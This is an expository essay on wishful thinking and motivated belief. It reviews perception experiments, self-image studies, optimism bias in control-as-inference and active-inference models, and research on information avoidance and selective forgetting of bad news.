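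Eye movements might even affect such scans directly. In *Individual face- and house-related eye movement patterns distinctively activate FFA and PPA* (Wang, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2019), people followed a dot across an empty background. The dot moved as people's eyes do when they look at faces or at houses, and following it was enough to produce different patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

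### Following a dot with the eyes

Wolf and colleagues tried to measure perception without asking people about it, and tracked where they looked. Their first experiment, with 60 people, tested whether motivation makes people see better. As participants moved their eyes towards a disc, it split into an upper and a lower disc. Each was covered in visual noise, and half of the discs also contained a faint digit. Participants then said whether one particular disc had contained a digit. If they correctly reported a digit, they earned its value in points, and they knew that one location mostly had high digits and the other mostly low ones.

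Sensitivity was slightly higher at the valuable location (a d′ of 0.63 compared with 0.45), but the difference just missed statistical significance. People's eyes also landed slightly closer to that location, and those whose eyes landed closest to it were best at detecting digits there. When Wolf and colleagues accounted for where people's eyes landed, the difference in sensitivity disappeared. A separate test found no difference in attention between the two locations before the discs appeared. People were also more willing to report a digit at the valuable location, but as with the football fan, this could have been a bias in either perception or response.

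The second experiment was meant to separate a change in what people see from a change in what they report. Twenty people followed two dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which had moved faster. Eyes following a moving object tend to move at the speed it seems to have, so eye speed can stand in for perceived speed. This worked well when nothing was at stake, with a correlation of 0.95 between eye movements and reports.

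Then came the reward. Half of the participants received 10 cents for correctly saying that the first dot was faster but only 1 cent for correctly saying that the second was. The other half had the opposite arrangement. Wolf and colleagues calculated how far the reward had shifted the reports and the eye movements, with 0 meaning no shift:

| Measure | Average shift towards the better-paid dot |
|---|---|
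| What people reported | 1.75 |
| How fast their eyes followed the dots | 0.04 |

People said that the dot with the higher reward was faster, but their eyes did not follow it any faster. Wolf and colleagues concluded that the reward had biased only the responses.

The result is striking, but the sample of 20 people was small. Wolf and colleagues chose that number after a pilot with two people suggested that three would be enough. In the full study, the difference between the two measures, relative to the variation between people, was only about a tenth as large as in the pilot. Given the spread of the results, the true shift in eye movements could plausibly have been as large as 0.9, about half the shift in the reports. Another reason for caution is that people's eye movements can differ from the motion they perceive in some conditions.

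The other reason concerns the payments. Suppose a participant thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the first dot was faster. If she says "first", she can expect 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents. If she says "second", she can expect 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 cents. She should say "first" even if she has no wish about the dots and has seen them perfectly well. In *Multiple brain networks contribute to the acquisition of bias in perceptual decision-making* (Chen, Jimura and colleagues, 2015), people who earned more for correctly reporting one direction of motion gradually learned to favour that answer. Earlier modelling had traced such effects to the starting point. Leong and colleagues avoided this problem because what people said did not affect whether their bets paid out. So the second experiment is good evidence that a payment can change reports without changing perception, but weaker evidence about what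 wishing does.

The third and fourth experiments used ambiguous pictures, including the seal-donkey figure and the B that could be a 13. In the third, 16 people looked freely at the pictures and pressed a button whenever what they saw flipped. Their gaze usually shifted about a third of a second before the flip, though for the B-13 figure the gap was less than a tenth of a second. When Wolf and colleagues asked the same people to make themselves see one version or the other, the participants looked at different parts of the picture for each version, although nobody had mentioned eye movements.

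The fourth experiment tested whether looking at a spot causes people to see the matching version of a picture. Twenty-four people had to keep their eyes on one of two spots while a picture appeared for about 300 milliseconds. Overall, where they looked did affect what they saw, including for blends of faces and houses. When people looked between the eyes of the face, a blend with 43 per cent face seemed evenly balanced to them. The blend had to be 49 per cent face to seem balanced when they looked at a prominent part of the house.

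Wolf and colleagues suggest that people in earlier studies looked at the parts of a picture that favoured what they wanted to see. This is plausible, but no single experiment of theirs tested whether wanting to see something changes where people look and, through that, what they see. Participants in the third and fourth experiments had nothing to gain from seeing a seal, so neither experiment shows that wanting to see one makes people look at its features. The seal-donkey figure was also the only one of the four drawings for which fixing the gaze had no significant effect. Fixing the gaze did have an effect for the B-13 figure, but Balcetis and Dunning's version was only an inch tall and disappeared after 400 milliseconds, which left little time to look around.

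The researchers preregistered only the first of the four experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. All the participants were students at one German university, and none judged anything about themselves.

### When one of the patterns is a threat

Much larger experiments have found a bias that eye movements can't easily explain. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, 2022) reports four preregistered experiments with 1,116 people in total. Participants had to identify which of two patterns was on the screen, for instance whether stripes tilted left or right. If one of the two patterns appeared, they had a one in three chance of getting a mild electric shock in the first experiment, or of losing money in the others. As in the study by Leong and colleagues, participants' answers could not change the outcome, and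 they earned bonuses for being right.

People correctly identified 78.0 per cent of the safe patterns and 69.7 per cent of the dangerous ones. The gap was about 4 percentage points with shocks, 17 in the second experiment, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. It was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart.

Anxious people might simply make more mistakes. Engelmann and colleagues tested this in two of the experiments by including rounds in which nobody could lose anything.

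| Percentage correct | Safe pattern | No threat in the round | Dangerous pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment (tilted stripes) | 77.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| Fourth experiment (coloured dots) | 79.7 | 75.7 | 71.1 |

Under threat, people were better than usual at recognising safe patterns and worse than usual at recognising dangerous ones, as one would expect if they leaned towards "safe" whatever they saw. If anxiety had only made them careless, they should have been worse at recognising both. Treating the averages from the second experiment as one person's answers, signal detection theory gives almost the same sensitivity (d′) under threat (1.0) as without it (1.1). But the criterion for calling a pattern dangerous rises from 0 without threat to about 0.24 under threat.

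People might also have believed that they could prevent a loss by giving the other answer. At the end of the last three experiments, Engelmann and colleagues asked participants what had caused the losses. The 77 per cent who correctly said that it was the pattern, not their answers, showed the same bias as everyone else.

Biased looking seems unlikely to explain the results with the striped patches. The patch appeared for only 150 milliseconds in the first experiment, and people usually need about 200 to begin an eye movement. In the dot experiment, by contrast, people had up to 40 seconds and could look wherever they liked.

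This still doesn't prove that the stripes looked different. As with the football fan, a shift in criterion could come from what people saw or from how they interpreted it afterwards. Engelmann and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their model, people first form an unbiased impression of the pattern and then talk themselves into a more comforting belief about it.

People also don't seem to have just said what was convenient. In the shock experiment, they also rated their confidence, and the payment scheme earned them the most if they rated it truthfully. Their ratings showed about the same bias as their answers. In the second experiment, when the pattern was dangerous and the possible bonus was £8, people were 10.9 percentage points less accurate than in rounds without a threat, which cost them an expected 87 pence. Raising the bonus made people concentrate harder but did not reduce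 the bias overall. In the dot experiment, it did reduce the bias among people who sometimes counted the dots, since counting gave them better evidence.

Motivation can therefore also bias what a person concludes from what she sees, a possibility that the choice between "seen" and "reported" leaves out. She can see a pattern accurately and report her belief about it honestly, but the belief can still be wishful. Her representation of the world is then biased even if her visual system worked correctly.

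### Recognising one's own face

A person's picture of her own face is part of her self-model, and she has far more reason to care about it than about the stripes, dots and seals in the studies so far. In 2008, Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch photographed people and blended each face, in varying amounts, with a very attractive or a very unattractive one. When asked to pick their real face out of a line-up of these versions, people tended to choose one that was more attractive than the original. They were also quicker to find an attractive version of themselves among other people's faces.

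This looks like wishful bias, and the choices can be checked against a correct answer because only one picture in the line-up was unaltered. The bias also correlated with indirect measures of self-worth, but not with self-reported self-worth. But people showed the same bias with a friend's face, though not with the face of someone they barely knew.

A motive could explain this, since people may like to think that their friends are attractive, but so could familiarity. People see their own face and their friends' faces in many photographs, and someone has usually thrown out the worst ones. Anyone who learned a face from such a collection would remember it as more attractive than it is, even without a motive to do so. The link with self-worth doesn't decide between these explanations, because someone who thinks well of herself may simply expect her face to be more attractive. A better test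 would be an experiment that randomly assigned people a reason to want to look attractive or unattractive.

People do seem to have a distinctive difficulty with their own faces. David White, Amy Burton and Richard Kemp later asked people to choose photographs that were good likenesses of themselves, and asked strangers who had seen them only briefly to choose too. Other people found it easier to match a face to the strangers' choices than to the photographs people had chosen of themselves. Vanity could explain this, but so could an outdated or otherwise inaccurate idea of how one looks, and the experiment does not establish the cause.

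Maister, De Beukelaer and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Self in the Mind's Eye* that seeing photographs of their real face, or slightly altered ones, in a line-up may correct the mental picture people have of themselves, which is what the researchers are trying to measure. If so, Epley and Whitchurch would have underestimated the error.

Maister and colleagues avoided the problem with a method called reverse correlation, which never shows people their own face. They made slightly different faces by adding random patterns to an average face. Each of 77 students saw 500 pairs of these faces and chose the one in each pair that looked more like them. Averaging the chosen faces gave a portrait of how the student seemed to picture herself. The portraits were only just recognisable, as other people matched them to the right face 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected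 from guessing.

The researchers then asked strangers to judge the students' personalities from the portraits and from ordinary photographs. Students who considered themselves extraverted, for example, tended to produce portraits that looked more extraverted than their photographs did. The effect, measured across five personality traits together, was small and only just statistically significant. The traits included neuroticism, which few people want to have. Students who felt better about how they came across to others produced more accurate portraits, and this was not because they were better looking. If a wish to look good were the main cause of error, we might expect these students to have flattered themselves most.

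A second experiment gives a clearer case of error in an unwelcome direction. Thirty-nine young women chose between pairs of blurred body outlines. In some rounds they chose the one more like their own body, and in others the one more like the body of a typical woman their age. The hip width in the self-portraits produced by these choices was almost unrelated to the women's real hip width. Women who were unhappy with their bodies gave the typical woman slimmer hips and tended to give themselves wider ones, though the second result on its own fell just short of statistical significance.

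Few of these women can have wanted to be wider than their peers, so the error isn't wishful bias. They seem to have pictured what they already believed or feared about themselves. But the influence may have run the other way, since a woman who pictures herself as wide may come to dislike her body. Maister and colleagues measured the women's attitudes to their bodies but did not change them, so they could not tell which way the influence ran. Either way, a motivational state may be involved, because fear is one too.

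### How accurate looking can produce a wrong picture

The case for a bias within perception rests mainly on brain scan results that eye movements might explain. There is stronger evidence that people's aims affect where they look, and that this affects what they see. Wolf and colleagues' result is therefore less reassuring than their paper's title suggests. Two fans who process what reaches their eyes equally well can still honestly disagree about whether a goal was scored if one was watching the goal line and the other was watching the ball.

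This differs from selection by relevance. In the maze experiments, people remembered the obstacles that blocked a good route, which was useful but unwelcome information. A person who looks only at the parts of a drawing that resemble a seal is choosing evidence by the answer it supports. This need not mislead her if she remembers that she hasn't looked for parts that resemble a donkey, but it will if she treats the parts she looked at as a fair sample of the drawing.

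People have a great deal of control over how they see themselves in this literal sense. Suppose that for years a man takes ten photographs of himself at a time, keeps the one he likes best and deletes the rest, as a mild way of avoiding unwelcome information. He sees each photograph he keeps accurately, and he could accurately report what is in it. But he has forgotten the ones he deleted, so when a friend takes an ordinary picture of him at a party, he thinks it has come out badly.

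## How preferences enter a probabilistic model

The man who wanted a coffee on his way to the park had a goal and, separately, an estimate of how likely the café was to be open. Some mathematical models of decision-making combine the two by representing the goal as a probability, like the agent's predictions, and using the rules of inference to work out what to do. With such a model, one can calculate when a goal distorts a prediction, by how much, and what would prevent it.

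### Planning backwards from success

Suppose a driver has to cross a mountain range. The motorway always gets her there an hour and a half late. A mountain pass would get her there on time, but snow closes it four days out of five, and she can't tell whether it is open until she reaches the top. If it is closed, she has to turn back and arrives three hours late. If each hour of lateness counts as a reward of −1, the motorway is worth −1.5 and the pass is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2.4 on average, so she should take the motorway.

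Control as inference replaces this sum with a question about probabilities. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the usual version. The modeller adds a variable O, which equals 1 if a step is "optimal" and 0 if it isn't. The probability that O equals 1 depends on the reward r for taking action a in state s:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Rewards have to be zero or negative for this to be a probability. For the driver, arriving on time counts as optimal with probability 1, an hour and a half late with probability 0.22, and three hours late with probability 0.05.

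The agent then assumes that O = 1 and infers what it must have done. This is a roundabout way to plan, but it lets researchers use their many inference tools on planning problems. It also works perfectly when every action has one certain result, because the most probable plan is then the one with the highest reward.

The trouble starts when results depend on chance. Assuming that O = 1 changes the agent's beliefs about everything that affects O, including things it can't control. If s′ is the next state, then

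p(s′ | s, a, O = 1) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) × p(O = 1 from then on | s′)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how likely the next state really is. The second is how well things would go from there, so good outcomes gain probability and bad ones lose it.

If the driver tried the pass 1,000 times, it would be open on 200 trips, and all 200 would count as optimal. It would be closed on the other 800, and about 5 per cent of those, or 40 trips, would count as optimal anyway. So the pass would be open on 200 of the 240 optimal trips, or 83 per cent. That figure is right for trips that turned out well, but the driver hasn't set out yet, so her chance of finding the pass open is still 20 per cent.

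Exact inference values an action by the logarithm of the probability that the action turns out to be optimal. For the pass, this is log(0.24), or about −1.43. The motorway is still worth −1.5, so exact inference wrongly ranks the pass higher, although the pass is really worth −2.4.

Levine explains that the agent is in effect assuming that it can influence chance events, with a penalty that depends on how far it moves them from the true odds. The −1.43 has two parts. If the pass were open 83 per cent of the time, the driver would lose half an hour on average, which accounts for −0.50. The other −0.93 is the penalty for moving the odds from 20 to 83 per cent. The driver would gladly accept that penalty if it let her clear the snow, but she has no way to clear it.

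### Holding the world fixed

The standard fix is to stop the agent from changing its beliefs about how the world works and let it infer only its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Levine shows that the agent then values an action by its average result, so the pass is worth −2.4 again and the driver's estimate of the chance that it is open stays at 20 per cent.

She will still sometimes take the pass, because the method chooses actions at random, with better ones more likely. The table shows what happens if she minds each hour of lateness more or less than in the original example, assuming she has no habit of taking either road.

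| How much she minds each hour | Believed chance that the pass is open, without the repair | Takes the pass, without the repair | Takes the pass, with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 53% | 44% | 39% |
| As in the example | 83% | 52% | 29% |
| Twice as much | 99% | 80% | 14% |

With the repair, the driver chooses more carefully when she has more to lose. Without it, having more to lose makes her more certain that the pass is open, and she takes it more often. This bias is purely wishful, because her error grows with how much she minds being late and would disappear if she didn't care when she arrived.

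More evidence about the snow wouldn't help her. She could check the records for the last thousand winters, confirm that the pass is open one day in five, and still get 83 per cent the next time she planned a trip.

Levine acknowledges a drawback of the repair, which is that the agent is no longer simply conditioning on success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes the result as a different problem, in which the agent looks for a good policy in a world whose dynamics are fixed. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) lists the optimism as a known challenge for planning by inference and discusses another remedy, a correction term that makes the agent maximise its expected reward.

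### When the unknown is the agent's own skill

The same arithmetic can produce a false self-image. Suppose now that the pass is open but icy, and only a skilled driver can get over it. The driver thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she is skilled enough. If she is, she will arrive on time, and if not, she will have to turn back and arrive three hours late. (This version is an illustration, not a published result.)

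If she assumes that she takes the pass and that things go well, the chance that she is skilled becomes

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

As before, she values the pass at −1.43 and prefers it to the motorway. Her opinion of herself improves even before she settles on a road. If she initially gives the two roads equal odds and assumes only that the trip goes well, she puts the chance that she is skilled at 53 per cent.

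Levine's equations allow this mistake. In the unrepaired method, the agent revises its beliefs about both its starting state and what happens next, and a modeller could treat the driver's skill as part of the starting state. His repair holds both sets of beliefs fixed, so the driver would still think she had a 20 per cent chance of being skilled until she got evidence about her driving.

An inflated belief about skill can do more damage than one about snow, because the driver might use the 83 per cent in other decisions, such as whether to give a friend a lift over the pass or buy winter tyres. A single attempt could correct her, since in this example a skilled driver never has to turn back, but she learns nothing by only planning a trip.

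### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, puts an agent's goal into the agent's model of what it will observe. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) starts with a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden states and actions produce observations. When someone stands near a stove, the warmth on her skin is an observation and the stove's temperature is a hidden state. She uses the model to infer the temperature from the warmth and to predict how warm she would feel if she moved closer.

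The agent's goals take the form of a preference prior, a probability distribution that treats wanted outcomes as likely. Da Costa and colleagues call this an "optimism bias". They measure the surprise of an observation o as −log p(o), so less probable observations are more surprising. Say a hill walker's model gives being warm a probability of 95 per cent and being cold a probability of 5 per cent. Being warm then has a surprise of 0.05 and being cold 3.0. If she is cold, she can reduce her surprise by putting on a coat.

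When the walker warms up, she also gains evidence for her model, which gave a high probability to her being warm. Self-evidencing means perceiving and acting in ways that keep producing evidence for one's own model. The walker must still notice that she is cold rather than fool herself. If her preference prior made her believe she was already warm, she would leave the coat in her bag. Da Costa and colleagues therefore use one quantity to fit her beliefs to what she has already sensed and another to compare her plans with her preferences.

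Her prediction that she will be warm may also be accurate, since she has a coat and will put it on. Da Costa and colleagues describe a preference as what an agent believes it is likely to work towards. Such a belief can be a sound forecast if the agent has enough control over the outcome. The driver has no control over the snow, so if she treats her preference for an open pass as a forecast, she will usually be wrong.

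Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compared the two frameworks in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*. In their account, control as inference adds the optimality variable to an otherwise accurate model of the world. Active inference has no such variable and biases the model itself, so that the model "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled". They say this contaminates the accurate model, and they connect it to the view that biased perception is crucial to acting well.

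The contrast is less clear than this, because control as inference keeps its model accurate only with the repair, which Millidge and colleagues assume in their version. Their equations for active inference also bias the agent's predictions less than their description suggests. The agent first predicts what it would observe if it carried out a plan, then uses the biased distribution to score those observations, so it can still predict that a plan will probably fail.

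They also found that active inference gives extra credit to plans that would teach the agent something, which might make it less prone to error. Control as inference encourages only random exploration. A driver who wanted to learn about the pass might go and look at it. But according to Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, the agent can lose interest in learning too soon. They prove that in some settings an agent that picks the highest-scoring action has a constant probability of giving up on the best one.

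The more recent *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) instead places the difference between active inference and control as inference in what the agent minimises. It writes preference priors as proportional to the exponential of the reward, as in control as inference, and multiplies them into the agent's model. In its analysis, the two approaches can share the same model, but an active inference agent minimises a quantity with extra terms, which make it seek information. Stopping the agent from counting on good luck takes a separate planning correction. In three simulated grid worlds, agents with both the extra terms and the correction did better than agents that lacked either one.

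### Is a preference prior a belief?

A defender of active inference could object that all this takes the word "prior" too literally. On this view, the agent uses a preference prior to choose actions but doesn't believe it as a person believes a claim about the weather. Da Costa and colleagues warn that by "beliefs" they mean probability distributions, not beliefs in the everyday sense. Kandemir and Çelikok describe preferences as a fixed prior that inference uses but doesn't update. This supports the objection, because a forecast would change with the evidence.

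Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, make the separation explicit. Their agents have one distribution for where a plan would probably take them and another for where they should be. The agents compare the two with a quantity called risk:

risk = Σ Q(s) log [Q(s) / P*(s)]

where Q(s) is the predicted probability of ending up in state s, P*(s) is its probability under the preference distribution, and Σ means adding up over all states. The risk is zero if the prediction matches the preference exactly, and it grows as they move apart.

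This formula can be applied to the original driver, whose only worry was the snow. If her preferences are proportional to the exponential of the reward, the figures are as follows:

| Outcome | Preference | Prediction if she takes the pass | Prediction if she takes the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 79% | 20% | 0% |
| An hour and a half late | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| Three hours late | 4% | 80% | 0% |

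The risk is 2.14 for the pass and 1.74 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway. Before, during and after planning, she predicts a 20 per cent chance that the pass is open. She never uses the 79 per cent as a forecast, and it would be absurd as one. The objection is right in a system like this.

Even here the agent can make choices that look wishful. If the motorway made her two hours late, the risk would be 2.07 for the pass and 2.17 for the motorway. She would therefore choose the pass, although it makes her 2.4 hours late on average. The formula favours plans with uncertain results because a spread-out prediction is easier to match with her preferences. Her estimate for the snow is still 20 per cent, although an observer might conclude that she was fooling herself about it.

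Torresan and colleagues saw something similar in simulations. Their agents had to learn to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves, and only 6 of the 256 possible move sequences succeeded. Agents that knew only the final goal sometimes rated failing sequences above successful ones. They had hardly tried the failing sequences, so their predictions of where these led were vague, and vague predictions had a low risk.

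The objection fails when the model doesn't keep the two distributions separate. In the model that Nuijten and colleagues start from, the preference prior and the true dynamics are factors in the same product. If the agent infers what will happen from the whole product, its predictions lean towards what it wants. The preference prior has then changed the agent's beliefs, even if the modeller meant it only as a device for choosing actions. To find out whether this has happened, one has to check what the agent predicts after planning. If the driver now puts the chance of an open pass at 83 per cent, her preference has become part of her forecast.

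Preferences can also affect beliefs indirectly, through the places an agent goes. Torresan and colleagues gave some agents a specific square to aim for at every step. From the eighth attempt on, these agents all reached the goal every time. But they learned less about how moves worked on the rest of the grid than agents that had to find their own way. They had little reason to visit those other squares, though their preferences contained no false information about them.

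Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent can stay wrong indefinitely in a related way. Their agent chooses how to group the states of the world, and it judges each grouping by how well it can predict its own labels. Suppose a driver labels every day "a driving day". Her label is always right, so she never learns that clear days and snowy days call for different roads. Such an agent keeps losing reward at a steady rate because nothing it experiences gives it a reason to change its grouping. This shows that an agent can keep confirming a poor model even without wishful bias, since this agent has no desire for its grouping to be correct.

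### What people's expectations look like

People's expectations about reward seem to behave more like beliefs than fixed preferences. In an experiment in *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, people learned which abstract shapes tended to come with rewards. Those who scored higher on an optimism questionnaire overestimated the chance of a reward when they were uncertain about a shape. This bias disappeared as their uncertainty decreased.

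An example shows why a belief would behave this way. Suppose an optimist approaches a new shape as if she had already seen it pay off in three of four trials, when its true rate is one in two. After four real trials, two of which pay off, her estimate is 5 out of 8, or 63 per cent. After a hundred, fifty of which pay off, it is 53 out of 104, or 51 per cent. Her optimism shrinks as evidence accumulates, while the unrepaired driver stays at 83 per cent however much she knows about the snow.

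The optimists showed no such bias about future losses, and the shapes had nothing to do with them personally. Wolpe, Wolpert and Rowe (2014), in *Seeing what you want to see*, studied something closer to the self-model. People aimed at a goal and then judged the result they had seen, and they also judged the results of actions that weren't their own. Their perception was more biased towards success when the results were their own. Wolpe and colleagues could explain this with a model in which people combine what they see with a prior that exaggerates how well they will do.

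That prior is a preference prior in one sense, since it gives a high probability to a wanted outcome. But a good fit doesn't show whether a wish produced the prior. People might be used to hitting what they aim at, or might remember their successes better than their failures.

### Feelings as evidence

In all these models, a goal distorts a belief because the inference is faulty or the agent began with a slanted prior. David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger proposed another explanation in 2024. They argue that two groups of people with opposite goals can start with the same beliefs, see the same evidence, follow Bayes's rule and still reach opposite conclusions. This happens, they argue, because adopting a goal gives people feelings they would not otherwise have had, which they treat as further evidence.

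The important quantity in their account is the affective prediction error, the difference between how a person expected to feel and how she actually feels. Suppose two law students read the same case file correctly, and each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. Both then follow Bayes's rule, treating their unexpected feelings about him as evidence. The student assigned to prosecute him dislikes him more than she expected to. She thinks that such a strong dislike is twice as likely if he is guilty, so she moves to odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The student assigned to defend him warms to him more than she expected and, by the same reasoning, moves to 33 per cent.

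Melnikoff and Strohminger built a formal model of this process and tested it in five experiments. According to Borghi and Shankar (2025) in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, the main result was that affective prediction errors shifted people's beliefs towards their desires. Borghi and Shankar consider the evidence compelling, but they had mixed success reproducing the results from the original data and code.

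They reproduced all the reported results of the first two experiments, but first had to work out which statistical models Melnikoff and Strohminger had used and rewrite part of the code. They reproduced part of the third experiment. They found no data or code for the fourth, because the folder labeled for it seemed to contain the files for the fifth. They used those files to reproduce some of the fifth experiment's results, but had too little information to reproduce the more complex analyses. The findings of the first three experiments also held when they added back participants who had failed attention checks.

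These gaps are a reason for caution about the last two experiments, but they are not evidence that the results are wrong. A reanalysis like this also can't show whether new participants would behave the same way, which would take a new experiment.

If Melnikoff and Strohminger are right, wishful thinking can be rational in the sense that people combine their evidence correctly, but the conclusions people reach this way may still be inaccurate. The law students can't both have moved closer to the truth, since the defendant is either guilty or not. Someone who heard about both feelings and trusted them equally would stay at 50 per cent, because the feelings would cancel out.

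The students overestimate how much a feeling tells them. If the prosecutor would have come to dislike the defendant whether or not he was guilty, her dislike is no evidence of guilt, and she should treat it as equally likely whether he is guilty or innocent. The mistake is understandable, because people sometimes dislike someone for a real reason they can't put into words. But it is still a systematic error caused by a goal, and it affects what she believes as well as what she argues in court.

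A person could go wrong about herself in the same way. The student who scored 62 on her mathematics exam might see correctly that the mark was not evidence either way about her ability. But if she also felt prouder than she expected, and took that pride to be twice as likely in a strong student as in a weak one, she would end up as overconfident as if she had misread the mark. Looking at the mark again wouldn't help. She would do better to recall whether she had felt any less proud after exams she turned out to have done badly on than after those she had done well on.

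## How people protect a favourable view of themselves

The student who scored 62 on her exam can't easily choose how proud to feel, but she can choose whether to look at the mark, how often to think about it, and what to do next to show herself that she is a mathematician. Economists treat such choices as ways of protecting a good opinion of oneself. Whether these choices lead to a false self-image depends a lot on how well a person understands her own habits.

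### What a good opinion is worth

Bénabou and Henkel model a self-image as a set of probabilities. They add a function V, which measures how well off a person expects to be from then on. V rises as she thinks better of herself, whether or not she is right.

How much a person gains from believing she is gifted depends partly on what she has already invested. Someone who has trained as a pianist for six years has more to look forward to if she is gifted than someone who has never touched a piano, so the belief is worth more to her. It also makes a seventh year of training look worthwhile. Bénabou and Henkel call this escalating commitment and give workaholism as an example. Escalating commitment can leave a person worse off over her life as a whole.

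But she can't simply decide to believe in her gift. She has to avoid, forget or give too little weight to evidence against it, or behave in ways that produce new evidence for it.

### Preferring not to know

Suppose the student thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is good at mathematics. A test would move her estimate to 70 or 30 per cent, with equal probability. If her opinion of herself is worth 8 to her at 70 per cent, 6 at 50 and 2 at 30, taking the test is worth (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 on average, and not taking it is worth 6. She will refuse the test even if the result would help her choose a course, as long as that help is worth less than 1. This happens whenever V is concave, meaning that bad news lowers V more than equally strong good news raises it.

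Refusing the test doesn't make her wrong. She stays at 50 per cent, which is the right estimate for the evidence she has.

The best-known experiment on avoiding information concerns generosity. In 2007, Dana, Weber and Kuang had people choose between two options that paid both themselves and a stranger. The stranger's payment depended on which of two equally likely situations they were in:

| Option | Chooser receives | Stranger receives if their interests conflict | Stranger receives if their interests agree |
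|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Among people who knew the interests conflicted, 74 per cent gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get four dollars more. Other people didn't know which situation they were in, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56 per cent clicked, and 87 per cent of those who didn't click took option A. Not clicking is odd for anyone who would really give up a dollar to help, since they need to know which option helps.

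Only 32 people had the chance to click and 19 were in the comparison group, but the result has held up. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. On average, 40 per cent avoided the information, and people behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid it than when they received it automatically.

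It is less clear that people avoid the button to protect their self-image. They might be confused, or they might not bother to click. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this by giving the chooser's payment to a third person. A chooser with nothing to gain can't be selfish, so she has no unflattering choice to hide from. Across six studies, 62 to 73 per cent of people avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 41 to 56 per cent still did when it wasn't. Exley and Kessler attribute only the difference to concern about one's image, which comes to between 14 and 34 per cent of the avoidance, depending on the study. (Bénabou and Henkel give the range as 19 to 34 per cent, which leaves out the lowest of the six results.)

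In one study, some people received both payments themselves, so the hidden information concerned only their own earnings. Looking would have raised those earnings by about 15 cents on average, from roughly 90 cents, but 55 per cent didn't look.

Avoidance also falls sharply when people have to decide explicitly whether to look, and Bénabou and Henkel see this as a sign that self-image matters. It is harder to think of oneself as generous after refusing outright to find out whom one is hurting. Exley and Kessler found the same fall, from 65 to 21 per cent, in a version of the original game. But avoidance also fell from 45 to 20 per cent in a related game where only other people's money was at stake, so an explicit question may simply make people pay attention.

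An experiment by Eil and Rao (2011) gives more direct evidence that people avoid facts about themselves. Participants who had come to believe they ranked near the top of their group on an IQ test would pay to learn their exact rank, while those who believed they ranked near the bottom would learn theirs only if they were paid.

### Forgetting the bad news

People often receive news about themselves without seeking it, but they can still forget it. Suppose half of all students are good at mathematics, and each student starts with a belief of 0.5 that she is one of them. Every student takes a test that gives good news with probability 0.7 to those who are good at mathematics and 0.3 to the others. By Bayes's rule, a student's belief should rise to 0.7 after good news and fall to 0.3 after bad news. Now suppose students remember all good news but forget half of all bad news. Out of 100 students,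 50 remember good news, 25 remember bad news and 25 remember nothing.

| What she remembers | Students | Belief if she takes a blank memory for no news | Belief if she knows her habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 50 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bad news | 25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nothing | 25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Students who assume that a blank memory means they received no news put the probability that they are able at 0.55 on average, although only half of them are. A student who knows that she forgets only bad news learns as much from a blank memory as she would have from the bad news, so she gains nothing by forgetting.

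Forgetting bad news would help her a little if remembering nothing could also mean that there was no news. Say there are 200 students and only half of them take the test. Then 125 students remember nothing, 100 because there was no news and 25 because they forgot it. If they know they tend to forget bad news, all 125 should hold a belief of 0.46. That is too high for the 25 who had bad news and too low for the 100 who had none, and the average over all 200 students is still 0.5. Bénabou and Henkel state the general rule that someone who follows Bayes's rule and fully understands how she selects her evidence can make her self-image less informative but can't bias it on average.

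In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) gave students an IQ test and placed each of them in a group of ten. The students estimated their chance of being in the top half of their group. For each student, a computer then picked three other group members at random and told the student whether she had scored higher than each of them. Students with the same rank could therefore get different news by chance, which let Zimmermann separate the effect of bad news from the effect of a low score. Some students gave a new estimate the same day, and others gave it a month later.

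| News | Average change the same day | Average change a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Good (beat two or three) | up 10.8 points | up 11.1 points |
| Bad (beat none or one) | down 14.2 points | down 3.8 points |

The effect of good news lasted, but most of the effect of bad news had gone within a month. Another 119 students took part in a version that tested their memory of the news. About twenty minutes after hearing it, all but one could repeat it correctly. A month later, 91 per cent of those with good news still could, compared with 50 per cent of those with bad news. The students with bad news tended to remember winning more comparisons than they had. They also recalled less about the IQ test, but no less about unrelated parts of the session.

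The students who got bad news had not entirely forgotten it. A quarter of them answered "I don't recall", which paid nothing, although a guess might have earned them two euros. When Zimmermann gave people a similar memory task about a list of numbers, only one in 45 chose that answer. Students with bad news also remembered it better when a correct answer paid ten times as much. Zimmermann warned another group, just after the feedback, that they would need an accurate view of their performance in a month. Bad news still lowered that group's estimates by about 16 points a month later.

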